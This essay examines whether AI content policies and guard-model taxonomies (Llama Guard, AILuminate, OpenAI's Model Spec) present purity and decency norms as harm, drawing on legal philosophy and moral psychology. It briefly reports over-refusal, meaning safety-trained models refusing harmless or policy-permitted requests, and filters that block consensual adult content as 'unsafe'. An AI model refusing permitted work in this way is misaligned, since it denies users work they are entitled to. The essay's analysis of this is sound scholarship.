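# Purity, decency and sacredness norms in AI content policies that speak of harm

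## The question and the distinctions it needs

Companies that build AI chatbots and image generators, and some of the standards bodies that test these systems, write rules, called content policies, about what the systems may produce. These policies list many things that plainly injure people, such as nerve gas, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. They often also list erotica, swearing and gore, and sometimes insults to religion. The lists have names like "hazards", "harms" and "unsafe content", although for some entries it is hard to name anyone who gets hurt.

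One small example is Llama Guard 4, a guard model that Meta publishes for developers to use as a filter. A guard model is separate from the chatbot and labels what users type or what the chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and that after "unsafe" a second line gives codes for the categories the text violates. Code S9 covers indiscriminate weapons, including high-yield explosives. Code S12 covers sexual content, including nude adults, "erotic descriptions" and explicit depictions of sex acts. If the model applies these definitions as written, an explicit love scene between two adults in a novel gets the same first line as instructions for a cluster bomb. The codes still distinguish the two, and developers can rewrite the categories. But a filter that acts only on the first line blocks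 both as "unsafe".

Entries like S12 may be moral norms of purity, decency or sacredness written in the vocabulary of harm, and training may then pass those norms on to the model. Or the entries may rest on harm in ways that their short definitions leave out. Psychologists disagree about whether people hold such norms apart from harm. In moral foundations theory, purity is a separate moral concern, while according to the rival theory of dyadic morality, people who condemn an act perceive a victim in it.

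### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

A hazard taxonomy is a list of named and defined categories of unsafe content, which engineers use to build tests and filters. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 resources that classify risks or harms. One of them, from Anthropic's early attempts to provoke its own models into bad behaviour, lists "adult content" alongside weapons and terrorism. MLCommons, a non-profit with members from industry and universities, published another taxonomy in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark that grades chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. *AILuminate* distinguishes hazard, risk and harm, which are often used interchangeably. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. It also states that the taxonomy was not developed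 to assess the risk of actual harm. Content can therefore be listed as a hazard because somebody thought it could lead to harm, even if nobody has measured whether it does.

A usage policy sets rules for a company's customers and users, whereas a model specification is a published document describing how the company wants its model to behave. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model should answer. If the "shopkeeper" is really a thief, OpenAI counts that as human misuse, which falls under its usage policies and may lead to action against the account. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI divides its specification into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. The drafters write mainly for human readers and usually aim up to three months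 ahead of what current models do. A sentence in a specification is therefore good evidence of what the company intends but weaker evidence of what its model does.

A guard model learns rules from examples that people have labelled. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the first version of Meta's filter. They wrote a taxonomy, with guidelines on what each category permits and forbids. They took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and generated both compliant and refusing answers with one of Meta's own models. An in-house team then marked 13,997 prompts, and the answer to each, as safe or unsafe and assigned the categories. Three quarters of these examples were used to fine-tune a small language model. During that training, the engineers sometimes deleted every category that an example violated from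 the list of rules supplied with it, and changed its label to "safe" without altering the text. For this model, then, "unsafe" means "breaks a rule on the list supplied", whether the rule is against erotica or bombs. MLCommons similarly tells the human annotators for *AILuminate* to judge strictly by the policy, whatever their personal views.

Harmlessness training changes the chatbot itself, so that it can refuse a request without a list of rules in front of it. People or another AI model judge its outputs, and engineers use those judgments to train it to avoid the outputs judged harmful. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to training its models on the document's principles and concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. It gives several reasons: training lags behind the text, training can inadvertently teach something inconsistent with the text, and a model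 can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. Training seems to matter more than the instructions a model receives afterwards. In notes from a Harvard course on AI safety, Yang and Crosier Samuel describe a classroom experiment by Hugh Van Deventer on over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a request that is harmless or that its own policy permits. Van Deventer compared an open model with a safety-trained version of it, under instructions ranging from none to 30 written rules. In this comparison and in other safety-trained models, the choice of model made far more difference than the choice of instructions.

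### Purity, decency and sacredness

A purity norm forbids acts that people see as degrading or contaminating the body or soul, even when no one is hurt. A decency norm governs what people may show or say in a given setting. A sacredness norm forbids disrespect toward something revered, such as a deity, scripture, flag or corpse.

The easiest way to tell decency, purity and sacredness norms apart is to ask what would remove the objection. Swearing usually breaks a convention of decency that depends on the setting, so changing the setting is enough. A word that could get a newsreader fired passes without notice among friends, and nudity is likewise acceptable in a doctor's surgery. A purity norm applies to the act in any setting. Someone who believes that pornography degrades its reader believes this whether he reads it on a train or behind a locked door. A sacredness norm depends on the object.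 Burning a scripture desecrates it, but burning an old telephone directory doesn't, though the physical act is much the same.

Erotica is hard to classify because it can break a decency norm when displayed on a billboard or a purity norm wherever it appears, and a rule that prohibits "erotica" doesn't show which norm its drafters had in mind. One act can also break several norms. In January 2003 someone covered the body of a Muslim woman, Habiba Mohammed, with rashers of bacon in a hospital morgue. *A Grave Offence*, an article on corpse desecration and the criminal law, opens with the case and defines desecration as treating sacred things and places with gross disrespect. The bacon violated a religious rule of purity. But people of no religion also revere dead bodies, and Sarah Joseph of the British Council of Muslims appealed to them when she called Mohammed "not only a Muslim but a human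 being".

### Harm, offence and immorality as such

Philosophers of law have long argued about which grounds can justify a prohibition, and their classification of those grounds can also be applied to AI companies' policies. Their conclusions about what the state may do don't transfer, because they mostly concern the criminal law, and a company that declines to write a sex scene isn't punishing anyone.

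John Stuart Mill framed the question in the nineteenth century when he argued that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that this principle excludes the person's own good, other people's distaste and the immorality of the act as grounds for using that power. The state may stop A from beating B, but it may not stop A from smashing his own furniture just because C hates the thought of it. Mill did accept that some acts which injure only the person who does them violate good manners when done in public, and that society may then forbid them as offences against decency.

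Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked this position in a 1958 lecture. He argued that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a recognised government, and that it will disintegrate if it fails to enforce that morality. On this view, called legal moralism, the immorality of an act is itself a reason to prohibit it, although privacy or liberty may outweigh that reason. Devlin therefore opposed punishing private homosexual acts even though he thought them immoral, a point that is widely misreported according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His main opponent, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, agreed that every society needs some shared morality, but replied that Devlin had confused this with the claim that a society is identical with the morality it has at one moment. If that claim were true, a society whose morals changed would cease to exist and be replaced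 by another.

Hart had the stronger case in that exchange. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) expects most modern readers to conclude that the disintegration thesis cannot be saved. He takes another of Devlin's arguments more seriously. Courts punish the more wicked of two thieves more severely, and even liberals approve, which seems inconsistent with the view that wickedness is not the law's concern. Feinberg answers by distinguishing the purpose of a practice from its fair operation. Football does not exist to improve anyone's character, yet its officials penalise a deliberate foul more heavily than an accidental one. The distinction is also useful for AI policies. A rule may operate in a moralising tone, as when a refusal lectures the user, but this does not prove that the rule has a moral purpose.

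Joel Feinberg gave the most careful liberal account of both harm and offence. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he defined harm as a setback to interests that results from another person's wrongful act. Losing a tennis final sets back a player's interests but wrongs nobody, so it doesn't count. (The rest of this discussion uses "harm" for any setback to interests, whether or not anyone did wrong.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty that matters for any policy written in terms of harm, which is deciding what counts as a person's interests. If moral goodness and dignity count, then degrading material harms its willing reader by definition, and the harm principle lets in the moral judgment it was supposed to exclude. Defenders of a harm principle also disagree about whether harm to oneself can justify coercion. Mill and Feinberg say it can't, while Hart and Joseph Raz sometimes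 accept that it can. All four reject legal moralism.

Offence is a disliked mental state, such as disgust, shock or embarrassment, that need not set back anyone's interests. Feinberg treated it as a second legitimate ground for law in *Offense to Others* (1985). Stanley Brubaker's 1986 review describes the book's central device, an imaginary bus ride on which the passenger meets 31 kinds of offensive conduct, from fingernails on a tablet to mourners who smash a corpse's face. Most readers will want the law to stop some of it. To decide how much, Feinberg borrowed a balancing test from nuisance law. The seriousness of an offence depends on how intense it is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they chose to be exposed to it. Feinberg weighed this against the reasonableness of the conduct, which depends on its importance to the person doing it, its social value, where it happens, whether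 there are less offensive ways to do the same thing, and whether it is done out of spite. The test supports limits on pornography to protect children and unwilling audiences, but no general ban, and it treats a stray obscenity on the radio as a "mosquito bite".

An erotic story that an adult requests from a chatbot counts for very little in this balancing, because the reader asked for it, could have avoided it, and is the only person who sees it. The same story would count for more if the reader had asked for a soup recipe.

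Some acts offend people even when done in private, because merely knowing that they happen is enough. Feinberg called this profound offence, and his examples include the mutilation of corpses and the desecration of religious icons. An ordinary nuisance is wrong because it offends people, whereas profound offence, in Brubaker's summary, arises because people already think the act wrong. Feinberg concluded that the complaint is not really about offence. In a passage set for discussion in an MIT OpenCourseWare course, he presents a dilemma to anyone who would punish unwitnessed and harmless acts, since their argument rests either on offence or on a tacit appeal to legal moralism. He made exceptions where the offence becomes personal, as for a widow who learns what experimenters did to her husband's face, and where people advertise the conduct obtrusively.

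Brubaker objects that this persuades only convinced liberals. A reader appalled at the desecration of an icon may find that feeling a better reason to reject liberalism than liberalism is to dismiss the feeling. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking profound offence seriously*, would let offence override free expression in some cases, especially when the speaker means to offend and the target cannot get away. By contrast, Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, warns that rules against offence can teach people to take more of it. Even Cohen-Almagor's view gives little support for restricting a private exchange between a willing user and a chatbot. A rule that restricts such an exchange needs to be justified by harm, immorality as such, or some interest of the company.

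### Three claims and a test

The suspicion that AI policies present moral norms as harm prevention combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

The claim about labels is that a policy lists an entry under harm, hazard or safety even though the entry's definition names no harm. Reading the policy texts is enough to settle this. Inan and colleagues, for example, call all their categories "harm types", and one of them covers any sexually explicit statement.

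The claim about reasons is that something other than harm explains why the rule exists. A definition that mentions no harm doesn't establish this, because the drafters may have had one in mind and not written it down. A rule can also rest on several grounds at once. Devlin wanted cruelty to animals to be a crime because it is immoral, and Hart wanted it to be a crime because animals suffer, but the text of the statute would be the same either way. AI companies also have a motive that Devlin and Hart did not need to consider. OpenAI's specification lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal. That interest is real, but a company's reputation suffers when other people disapprove of what it does. If they disapprove of erotica on grounds of purity, the purity norm has shaped the policy indirectly, even if nobody at the company shares it.

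The claim about transmission is that the trained model has taken on the norm itself. A model that refuses to write erotica may have learned only to avoid certain words and scenes. To show that it has taken on the norm, one would have to find it applying the norm to cases the rule doesn't cover, for instance by condemning a harmless but disgusting act that no policy mentions.

Three questions help to sort the rules themselves:

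1. Does the definition name an effect on someone, or only a property of the content?
2. Who is worse off if the model produces the content?
3. Would the rule lapse for a consenting adult alone?

The first case is instructions for self-harm. *AILuminate* prohibits responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Those verbs tie the response to an act that injures a person, so the definition refers to an effect. The person harmed is the user. The rule still applies when the user is an adult alone, which is probably the case its drafters worried about most. This is paternalism, which Mill would have rejected as a ground for law. Feinberg could accept part of it, because he allowed intervention that carries out a person's own will, and someone in a crisis may not be choosing freely. Either way, the rule is about harm, so a "no" to the third question is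 not enough to show that a rule is moralistic.

The answers are different for a non-consensual nude image. *AILuminate*, which tests only text, lists the non-consensual sharing of intimate content among sex-related crimes, and again prohibits responses that enable, encourage or endorse it. The person depicted is the one made worse off, so her consent matters a great deal and the viewer's is irrelevant. If harm is a setback to interests and not a feeling, she can also be harmed without knowing that the image exists, unlike in any case of offence. Two nude images could look identical even if only one of them wronged anybody, and a rule like Meta's, which covers all "depictions of nude adults", does not distinguish between them.

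The wording changes for consensual erotica. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), a developer's page for the same guard model, uses "enable, encourage, or endorse" in its entry on self-harm but simply "Responses that contain erotica" in its entry on sexual content. The second phrase describes the text without mentioning an effect on anyone. *AILuminate* allows a chatbot to encourage consensual sex acts and describe them clinically, but not to produce pornography or engage in erotic chat. This distinction is odd because it rules out arousing depictions of acts that the chatbot may encourage. Nobody is obviously worse off, since the characters are invented and the reader asked for the story. Erotica might still harm a child who gets access or an adult who uses it heavily over time, but whether it does is an empirical question.

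The answer to the third question depends on the policy. MLCommons classes sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, accepts that it may be a desired feature that poses no hazard, and lets those who apply the standard leave the category out. A rule that applies to some audiences but not others looks like a decency norm or a precaution for children. If a company kept the rule even for a verified adult who was alone, with no evidence of injury to that adult or anyone else, neither decency nor the protection of children would explain it. The remaining explanations would be a purity norm or the company's fear for its reputation.

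## Experiments on whether people judge impurity apart from harm

Suppose an employee of an AI company drafts a hazard taxonomy and includes erotica as a harm. According to dyadic morality, she sincerely perceives a victim, as people ordinarily do when they judge something immoral. Moral foundations theory allows that she may instead be describing a concern for purity as harm, perhaps without realizing it. The policy texts don't show which theory is right, but psychologists have been running experiments to find out for more than thirty years.

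In these experiments, "harm" usually means perceived harm. People may perceive harm to a soul, a dead man's spirit or a country, so the word covers much more than setbacks to someone's interests.

### The flag in the bathroom

Much of the debate goes back to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Children say that hitting someone is wrong everywhere, even in a country where adults permit it. They also say that a boy shouldn't come to school without his uniform, but could at a school with different rules. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) explain in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* that Turiel thought children draw this line by looking for intrinsic harm to other people. He assigned acts that mainly affect the person doing them to a third, personal domain outside morality.

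On Turiel's account, the decency norms against swearing and nudity are mostly conventions, but he allowed that a breach of convention can become a moral matter when it hurts onlookers. A woman who wears a bikini to a funeral distresses the mourners, and a person whose morality is entirely about harm can condemn her for that.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that the distinction was universal. He and his colleagues interviewed people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar and in the United States about food, clothing and sex roles as well as violence. The Indian groups believed that some rules Americans often saw as conventions were universal moral obligations, such as the rule that a widow must not eat fish. Shweder later distinguished three ethics that cultures rely on to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice, and the ethics of community deals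 with duty and respect. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should avoid pollution, and an act can degrade the person without hurting anyone else.

In a good reply, Turiel and his colleagues pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore thought the widow's meal harmed someone, while Americans did not. The two groups might agree that it is wrong to injure a spouse and disagree only about whether a widow does so by eating fish.

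To meet this objection, Haidt and colleagues asked every participant directly whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children aged 10 to 12 in Recife and Porto Alegre, Brazil, and in Philadelphia. In each city they compared a richer group with a poorer one. The richer adults were university students, and the poorer adults included maids, gardeners and night-school pupils. All the adults heard five stories about private acts chosen to offend without injuring anyone. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and in a third, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. The other two were about a broken promise to a dying mother and a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret.

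The interviewers asked whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way" and whether the custom would be wrong in a country where everyone followed it. The answers from the adults, in per cent, were:

| Adults | Stop or punish: flag story | Stop or punish: average of five stories | Wrong everywhere: average of five stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 23 | 35 | 26 |
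| Porto Alegre, poorer | 53 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 17 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 0 | 19 | 14 |

Social class mattered much more than country, as Haidt later stressed. Half of the poorer Philadelphians wanted someone to stop or punish the woman with the flag, but none of the 30 students did.

Most people found no victims in the stories. In the flag story, 8 per cent of adults thought the woman might harm herself, mainly through guilt, and 12 per cent named another victim, usually "the country". A few said the flag was hurt. Across all five stories, only 13 per cent of the answers named a victim other than the person acting, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they perceived. When the researchers kept only cases in which someone had explicitly called the act both harmless and bothersome, the wish to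 punish did not weaken, and among the poorer Philadelphians it rose from 63 to 78 per cent.

The researchers then checked which answer more often matched moral condemnation. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered by an act matched calling it universally wrong in 70 per cent of cases, while seeing harm in it matched in only 56 per cent. In the permissive groups, which included all the students, seeing harm matched in 66 per cent of cases and being bothered in 55 per cent.

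This is strong evidence that some people condemn acts in which they report no victim, but weaker evidence about purity. Adults explaining their judgments appealed to disgust, sin or human dignity only 12 per cent of the time, and the chicken story was the only one where such reasons came first. Poorer adults more often spoke of duty and respect, or restated the rule. The groups were small, and the researchers recruited adults differently in each city. In Philadelphia all the students were White and all the poorer participants Black, so differences attributed to class may also reflect race and other factors.

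The uniform story, which the researchers included for comparison, is also relevant to company rules because it shows that people can want a rule enforced while regarding it as a local arrangement. Among the Philadelphia students, 62 per cent would have stopped or punished the boy who came to school in ordinary clothes, but only 7 per cent thought what he did was wrong everywhere.

### Purity as a foundation of its own

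Haidt and others developed Shweder's idea into moral foundations theory. The theory originally proposed that people have five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced. Purity supposedly began as disgust that protected people from poisonous food and infectious corpses, and cultures then extended it to sex, the body and the sacred. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which explains the theory to people who label moral language in online comments, defines purity as covering both physical cleanliness and the "spiritual sacredness of objects, humans, and groups". The theory's "purity" therefore includes what the previous section called sacredness norms.

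The theory's usual instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In its purity items, respondents judge, among other things, whether chastity is an important virtue and whether it matters to right and wrong that someone did something "unnatural or degrading". One item states that people should not do revolting things "even if no one is harmed". Someone who agrees accepts in principle that an act can be wrong without harming anyone, but may still see harm in a particular revolting act.

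In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that split fairness into equality and proportionality and kept purity. One of the new purity items measures whether people's casual use of foul language upsets the respondent. Turiel would probably have classed most foul language as a matter of convention, so the two traditions disagree about a common entry in content policies.

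*Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a competing theory, morality-as-cooperation, that has no domain for purity. The theory derives morality from the problems of living and working together, and its seven domains include family values, reciprocity and property rights.

A questionnaire can show that people value purity, but not that they judge impure acts differently from harmful ones. Researchers have looked for such differences in how much people care about intention and about the amount of harm or impurity involved.

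Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, compared harmful acts with incest and eating taboo food. Innocent intentions excused people less when the act was impure. Participants judged someone who committed incest unknowingly more harshly than someone who injured a person by accident. But they judged a failed attempt to hurt somebody more harshly than a failed attempt to commit incest. The result has held up so far, though FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications lists only one repetition, by Gilad Feldman's students in 2021, which reproduced most of the experiments.

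The interpretation is less certain. In *Mental states*, a recent review, Kupfer et al. (2026) agree that the weight people give to intention varies with the type of judgment, but note that it also varies between people and situations. They suggest that a single adaptive system relies more or less on information about other minds depending on the advantages and disadvantages. If so, a difference in the weight given to intention wouldn't require a separate mechanism for purity.

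Amount also seems to matter less in judgments of impurity than in judgments of harm. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of violence and maltreatment depend heavily on how often the act happens and how much of it there is, but that these made relatively little difference for sacrilege and deviant sex. This is what one would expect if impurity works like contamination, where a small amount is enough to spoil the whole.

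Even for suicide, which is clearly harmful, ratings of impurity predict people's moral judgments better than ratings of harm do. In *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) combined six studies and found that ratings of impurity, such as the belief that suicide taints the soul, accounted for 34.5 per cent of the variation in how immoral people thought suicide was. Ratings of harm accounted for 5.6 per cent. In the four studies that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the purity scale accounted for 30.3 per cent of the variation and the harm scale for none.

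These figures measure what explains the differences between people, and a belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain a difference. If almost all the participants thought suicide very harmful, harm could have been important to everyone's judgment and still have scored close to zero. The study also concerns condemnation of the person who dies, whereas a content policy usually concerns a chatbot that might encourage the death. Still, it shows that people can disagree about the morality of a plainly harmful act mainly on grounds other than harm.

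### The case that every wrong has a victim

Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that these acts seem harmless mostly to the researchers. Under their theory of dyadic morality, people recognise immorality by comparing an act with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) deny that people intuitively recognise harmless wrongs or have separate moral foundations. They accept that values differ, and attribute much of the difference to what people perceive as harmful.

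In theory, the mind fills in any missing part of the template, a process Gray calls dyadic completion. Gray, Schein and Ward tested this idea in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). Their participants tended to see victims in supposedly victimless wrongs, and saw more of them when they had to answer quickly. This is evidence against the view that people condemn the act first and then invent a victim to justify themselves, because inventing reasons takes time, so a time limit should have reduced the number of victims.

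In the dispute over suicide, Gray used the same reasoning against Rottman and colleagues, who had excluded their fastest participants. He argued that these participants were answering most intuitively and so were the most likely to perceive harm. Rottman and colleagues replied that speed didn't correlate with perceived harm in their first study, and that the link between harm and immorality was if anything stronger among the slower half. But their participants chose their own pace, and Rottman and colleagues doubt that a fast answer is an intuitive one. The experiment with a time limit is the better test. It shows that people can perceive harm quickly, but not that they perceive it before impurity.

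Gray's group also challenged the best-known demonstration of harmless wrongs. Haidt had told participants about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex and use contraception, and asked why this was wrong. Whenever someone mentioned a danger such as deformed children, the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled it out. People ran out of reasons but did not change their minds, a result known as moral dumbfounding. Royzman, Kim and Leeman, in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow. It is reasonable to doubt a psychologist's assurance that sex between siblings will leave a family undamaged. Participants who doubted it were condemning an act they thought was risky, so their judgments aren't evidence that people condemn acts they consider harmless.

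This criticism weakens the 1993 study less, because the participants themselves said whether anyone was hurt. The kissing story was the only one of the five where a majority of adults mentioned some possible harm.

Another complaint, made by Gray and Keeney in *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), is that the standard purity scenarios are odder and milder than the standard harm scenarios. Researchers were comparing murder and assault with such things as crawling naked on a stage while pretending to be an animal. Differences between the two sets might therefore come from strangeness or severity rather than purity. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, a study by psychologists who do take purity seriously, adds that a typical harm example, such as sticking a pin into a child's palm, has an obvious victim, while a typical purity example, such as eating human flesh in private, mainly involves oneself.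 A user who asks a chatbot for erotica is also acting on himself, so experiments on private impure acts are closer to his case than experiments on assault.

When people rate the same acts for impurity and harm, the two ratings can correlate above 0.86, according to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022). A correlation that high means the ratings measure nearly the same thing. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* found more separation. Its participants gave purity violations an average of 5.70 for impurity and 4.14 for harmfulness, and gave harm violations 4.19 for impurity and 5.09 for harmfulness. They could tell impurity from harm but still rated the impure acts as fairly harmful. When they imagined doing the acts to themselves, they rated both kinds of violation almost equally harmful.

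Harm can also predict moral judgment better than disgust does. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed a survey about genetically modified food in which some opponents had said they would reject it whatever the benefits. Among these self-declared absolutists, perceived risk and harm accounted for 30 times more variation in moral judgment than disgust did. This is nearly the opposite of the result for suicide, although the predictors differed, since disgust is a feeling and impurity a judgment. The contrast still suggests that a percentage found for one topic may not hold for another, so neither figure should be assumed to apply to pornography.

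Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto answered Gray's group in a post for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They concede that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, certainly in the West, and that people do infer victims when none are apparent. Their main objection is that Gray's group defends two different claims, a bold one that all morality reduces to harm and a modest one that harm is the most important concern. The experiments mostly support the modest one. They also object that Gray's group treats the foundations as sealed-off mental modules, so that any perception of harm in an impure act seems to refute moral foundations theory. The theory requires only that the mind is prepared in advance to moralise certain concerns.

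Their best point is that differences in perceived harm need explaining. If conservatives perceive harm when someone burns a flag in private and liberals don't, it explains little to say that both groups condemn what they perceive as harmful. A concern for purity or loyalty might explain why they perceive harm in different cases.

As a compromise, Rottman and colleagues suggest that assessing purity might drive some judgments and regularly lead people to perceive harm afterwards. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, reaches a compatible view. He reads Turiel's theory as describing the features that people associate with moral violations, such as harmfulness, and moral foundations theory as describing which acts different people count as violations. Someone might class an act as a violation because it disgusts her and then attribute harm to it because violations are usually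 harmful. In that case, a drafter who calls erotica a harm would be sincere, even though purity was the reason for her rule.

This compromise is more plausible than either extreme on the present evidence. It fits the findings that poorer Philadelphians condemned acts they called harmless and that participants saw victims when rushed. But no experiment described here establishes which of the two perceptions arises first.

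### What purity means

Gray and colleagues later attacked the concept itself. They collected 158 papers published between 1990 and 2019 that defined moral purity, and sorted the definitions by content. They found about nine meanings:

- 137 papers mentioned things that elicit disgust, 129 the avoidance of germs and contaminants, and 124 chastity or sexual taboos.
- 87 mentioned the natural order, 81 respect for God, and 79 the integrity of the soul.
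- 40 mentioned self-control, 37 immorality in general, and 24 the avoidance of bad thoughts.

The average definition combined between three and four of these. In 116 papers, the definition of purity differed at least partly from the measure. About three quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, openly or by implication. Gray and colleagues conclude that psychologists have mostly defined purity by what it isn't, and that such a category will contain almost anything, just as "animals that are not cats" includes both woodpeckers and sponges.

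Ordinary people also find purity a loose category. In related experiments by Gray and colleagues, Americans rated purity violations as less similar to one another than harm or disloyalty violations were. They also thought the purity examples fitted the definition of purity less well than the other examples fitted theirs.

Part of this criticism is hard to answer. If "impure" can mean "immoral in general", then finding that impurity predicts condemnation is close to finding that immorality predicts immorality. Some of the suicide evidence is open to this objection because participants rated the same act for both impurity and immorality. The questionnaire scores are less open to it because the items don't ask about suicide, but they may partly measure religious belief.

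However, the criticism doesn't prove that harm underlies judgments of impurity. Gray's own concept of harm has to cover a broken arm, a polluted soul and a dishonoured country, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto similarly criticise its breadth. Gray and colleagues answer that harm at least has clear central cases, such as child abuse and murder, on which both theories agree. That seems right, but the disputed entries in content policies are not close to those cases.

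Those entries are best examined separately. Erotica concerns sexual taboos, gore mainly concerns disgust and dead bodies, and blasphemy concerns respect for God. Someone who rejects one on grounds of purity may not mind the others. People who don't care about chastity can still have other purity concerns. Gray and colleagues give the example of liberals who consider the natural environment sacred. A questionnaire with many items on sex and few on pollution will make conservatives look like the only people who care about purity.

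### What each theory predicts for a content policy

Moral foundations theory predicts that a list of forbidden content will include sexual taboos, mutilated bodies and sacrilege wherever its drafters, or the public they answer to, moralise purity. People who moralise purity might naturally call these entries "obscene" or "degrading", but drafters who want to persuade a wider audience have a reason to write "harm" instead. Gray and colleagues cite an analysis of political advertisements in which 45 per cent used the language of harm and 3 per cent the language of purity. The Philadelphia students of 1993 likewise justified 59 per cent of their judgments by appeal to harm, rights or freedom, far more than any other group.

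Those students are a puzzle for the theory because the people who write AI policies presumably resemble them more than they resemble the maids and gardeners of Porto Alegre. The students were the least inclined to condemn harmless acts, so if drafters wrote only their own morality into the rules, purity entries should be rare. Where such entries are common, either the drafters perceive harm in the material or they are deferring to someone else's morality, such as that of customers or governments.

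Dyadic morality predicts that drafters will use the word "harm" in any case, and that they will be able to name a victim if asked. For erotica, the victim might be a child who finds it, women in general, or the reader. Drafters should name those they believe are vulnerable, and their rules should be strictest where they perceive the most damage. If the theory is right, drafters sincerely believe their claims about harm, though they could still be wrong about who gets hurt.

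Turiel's distinction suggests treating rules on swearing and ordinary nudity as conventions, like a school uniform rule. A company would enforce them but accept different rules elsewhere. They would probably appear under a heading such as tone, style or audience, with a setting that lets customers turn them off. A company that lists swearing as a hazard beside weapons has either treated a convention as a moral rule or put everything it wants to filter under one heading.

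Researchers therefore can't distinguish the theories by the word "harm" in a heading, or by a named victim now that both sides accept dyadic completion. A better test is to change the perceived harm and see whether the rule changes too, as in the earlier case of the verified adult. Once a company trusts its age checks, dyadic morality predicts that a ban on erotica will loosen for adults, unless the drafters perceive another victim. Because drafters can nearly always find another victim, the test works only if they state in advance which injury the rule prevents and what evidence would lead them to drop the rule.

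Researchers could also ask drafters to rate many kinds of content for likely harm, then compare how strictly the policy treats kinds with equal ratings. If it restricts a sex scene more tightly than a non-sexual passage with the same rating, perceived harm doesn't explain the difference. Concern for purity might, or fear for the company's reputation, and researchers could distinguish the two only by looking at rules that customers and journalists never see.

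The experiments on intention and amount suggest further signs that a rule is based on purity. A rule based on harm should usually distinguish a novelist from a stalker and one mild sentence from a hundred explicit pages, whereas a rule based on purity should depend less on either intention or amount. But a flat ban is also easier to write and to train into a filter, so a flat ban on erotica is evidence of a purity norm only if the same policy considers intention and amount for violence or drugs.

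## What the definitions in hazard taxonomies say

A typical entry in a hazard taxonomy is a heading followed by a sentence or two of definition. Taxonomies seldom explain why a rule exists, but their definitions are enough to test the claim that they label entries as harms without naming any harm.

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected 174 entries from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies to find out whether any had a category for a child who mentions in passing that someone at home is hurting her. They found none. Their appendix prints the definitions side by side, so it also shows how companies define erotica, profanity and gore, although the study wasn't about sex or swearing.

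### Acts and contents

Llama Guard 3 and 4 each have 14 categories. Six of these, from violent crime to self-harm, cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" something. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines these verbs for a closely related taxonomy. A response enables an action if it gives information well beyond common knowledge, and encourages it if it indicates that someone should do it. In both cases an annotator has to consider an act outside the text. Other Llama Guard entries identify someone who is harmed, such as the living person whose reputation a defamatory answer injures, but an annotator can apply the entry on erotica by reading only the text.

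The difference matters most for fiction. *AILuminate*'s guidance for annotators lets characters say things that the chatbot may not say in conversation, so one bank robber in a story can urge another to go through with the heist. This is easy to justify, because the robber is encouraging his accomplice, not the user. The same argument doesn't justify an explicit love scene, because the rule forbids the explicit content itself, whoever is speaking. Read literally, the standard lets a chatbot describe a murder for a novelist but not explicit sex between a husband and wife.

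The wording is still only a rough guide to whether a rule concerns harm. Llama Guard's entry on specialised advice covers responses that "contain" financial, medical or legal advice. It doesn't mention a victim either, though readers can easily think of one, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors also only describes content, but few people would conclude that it has nothing to do with harm.

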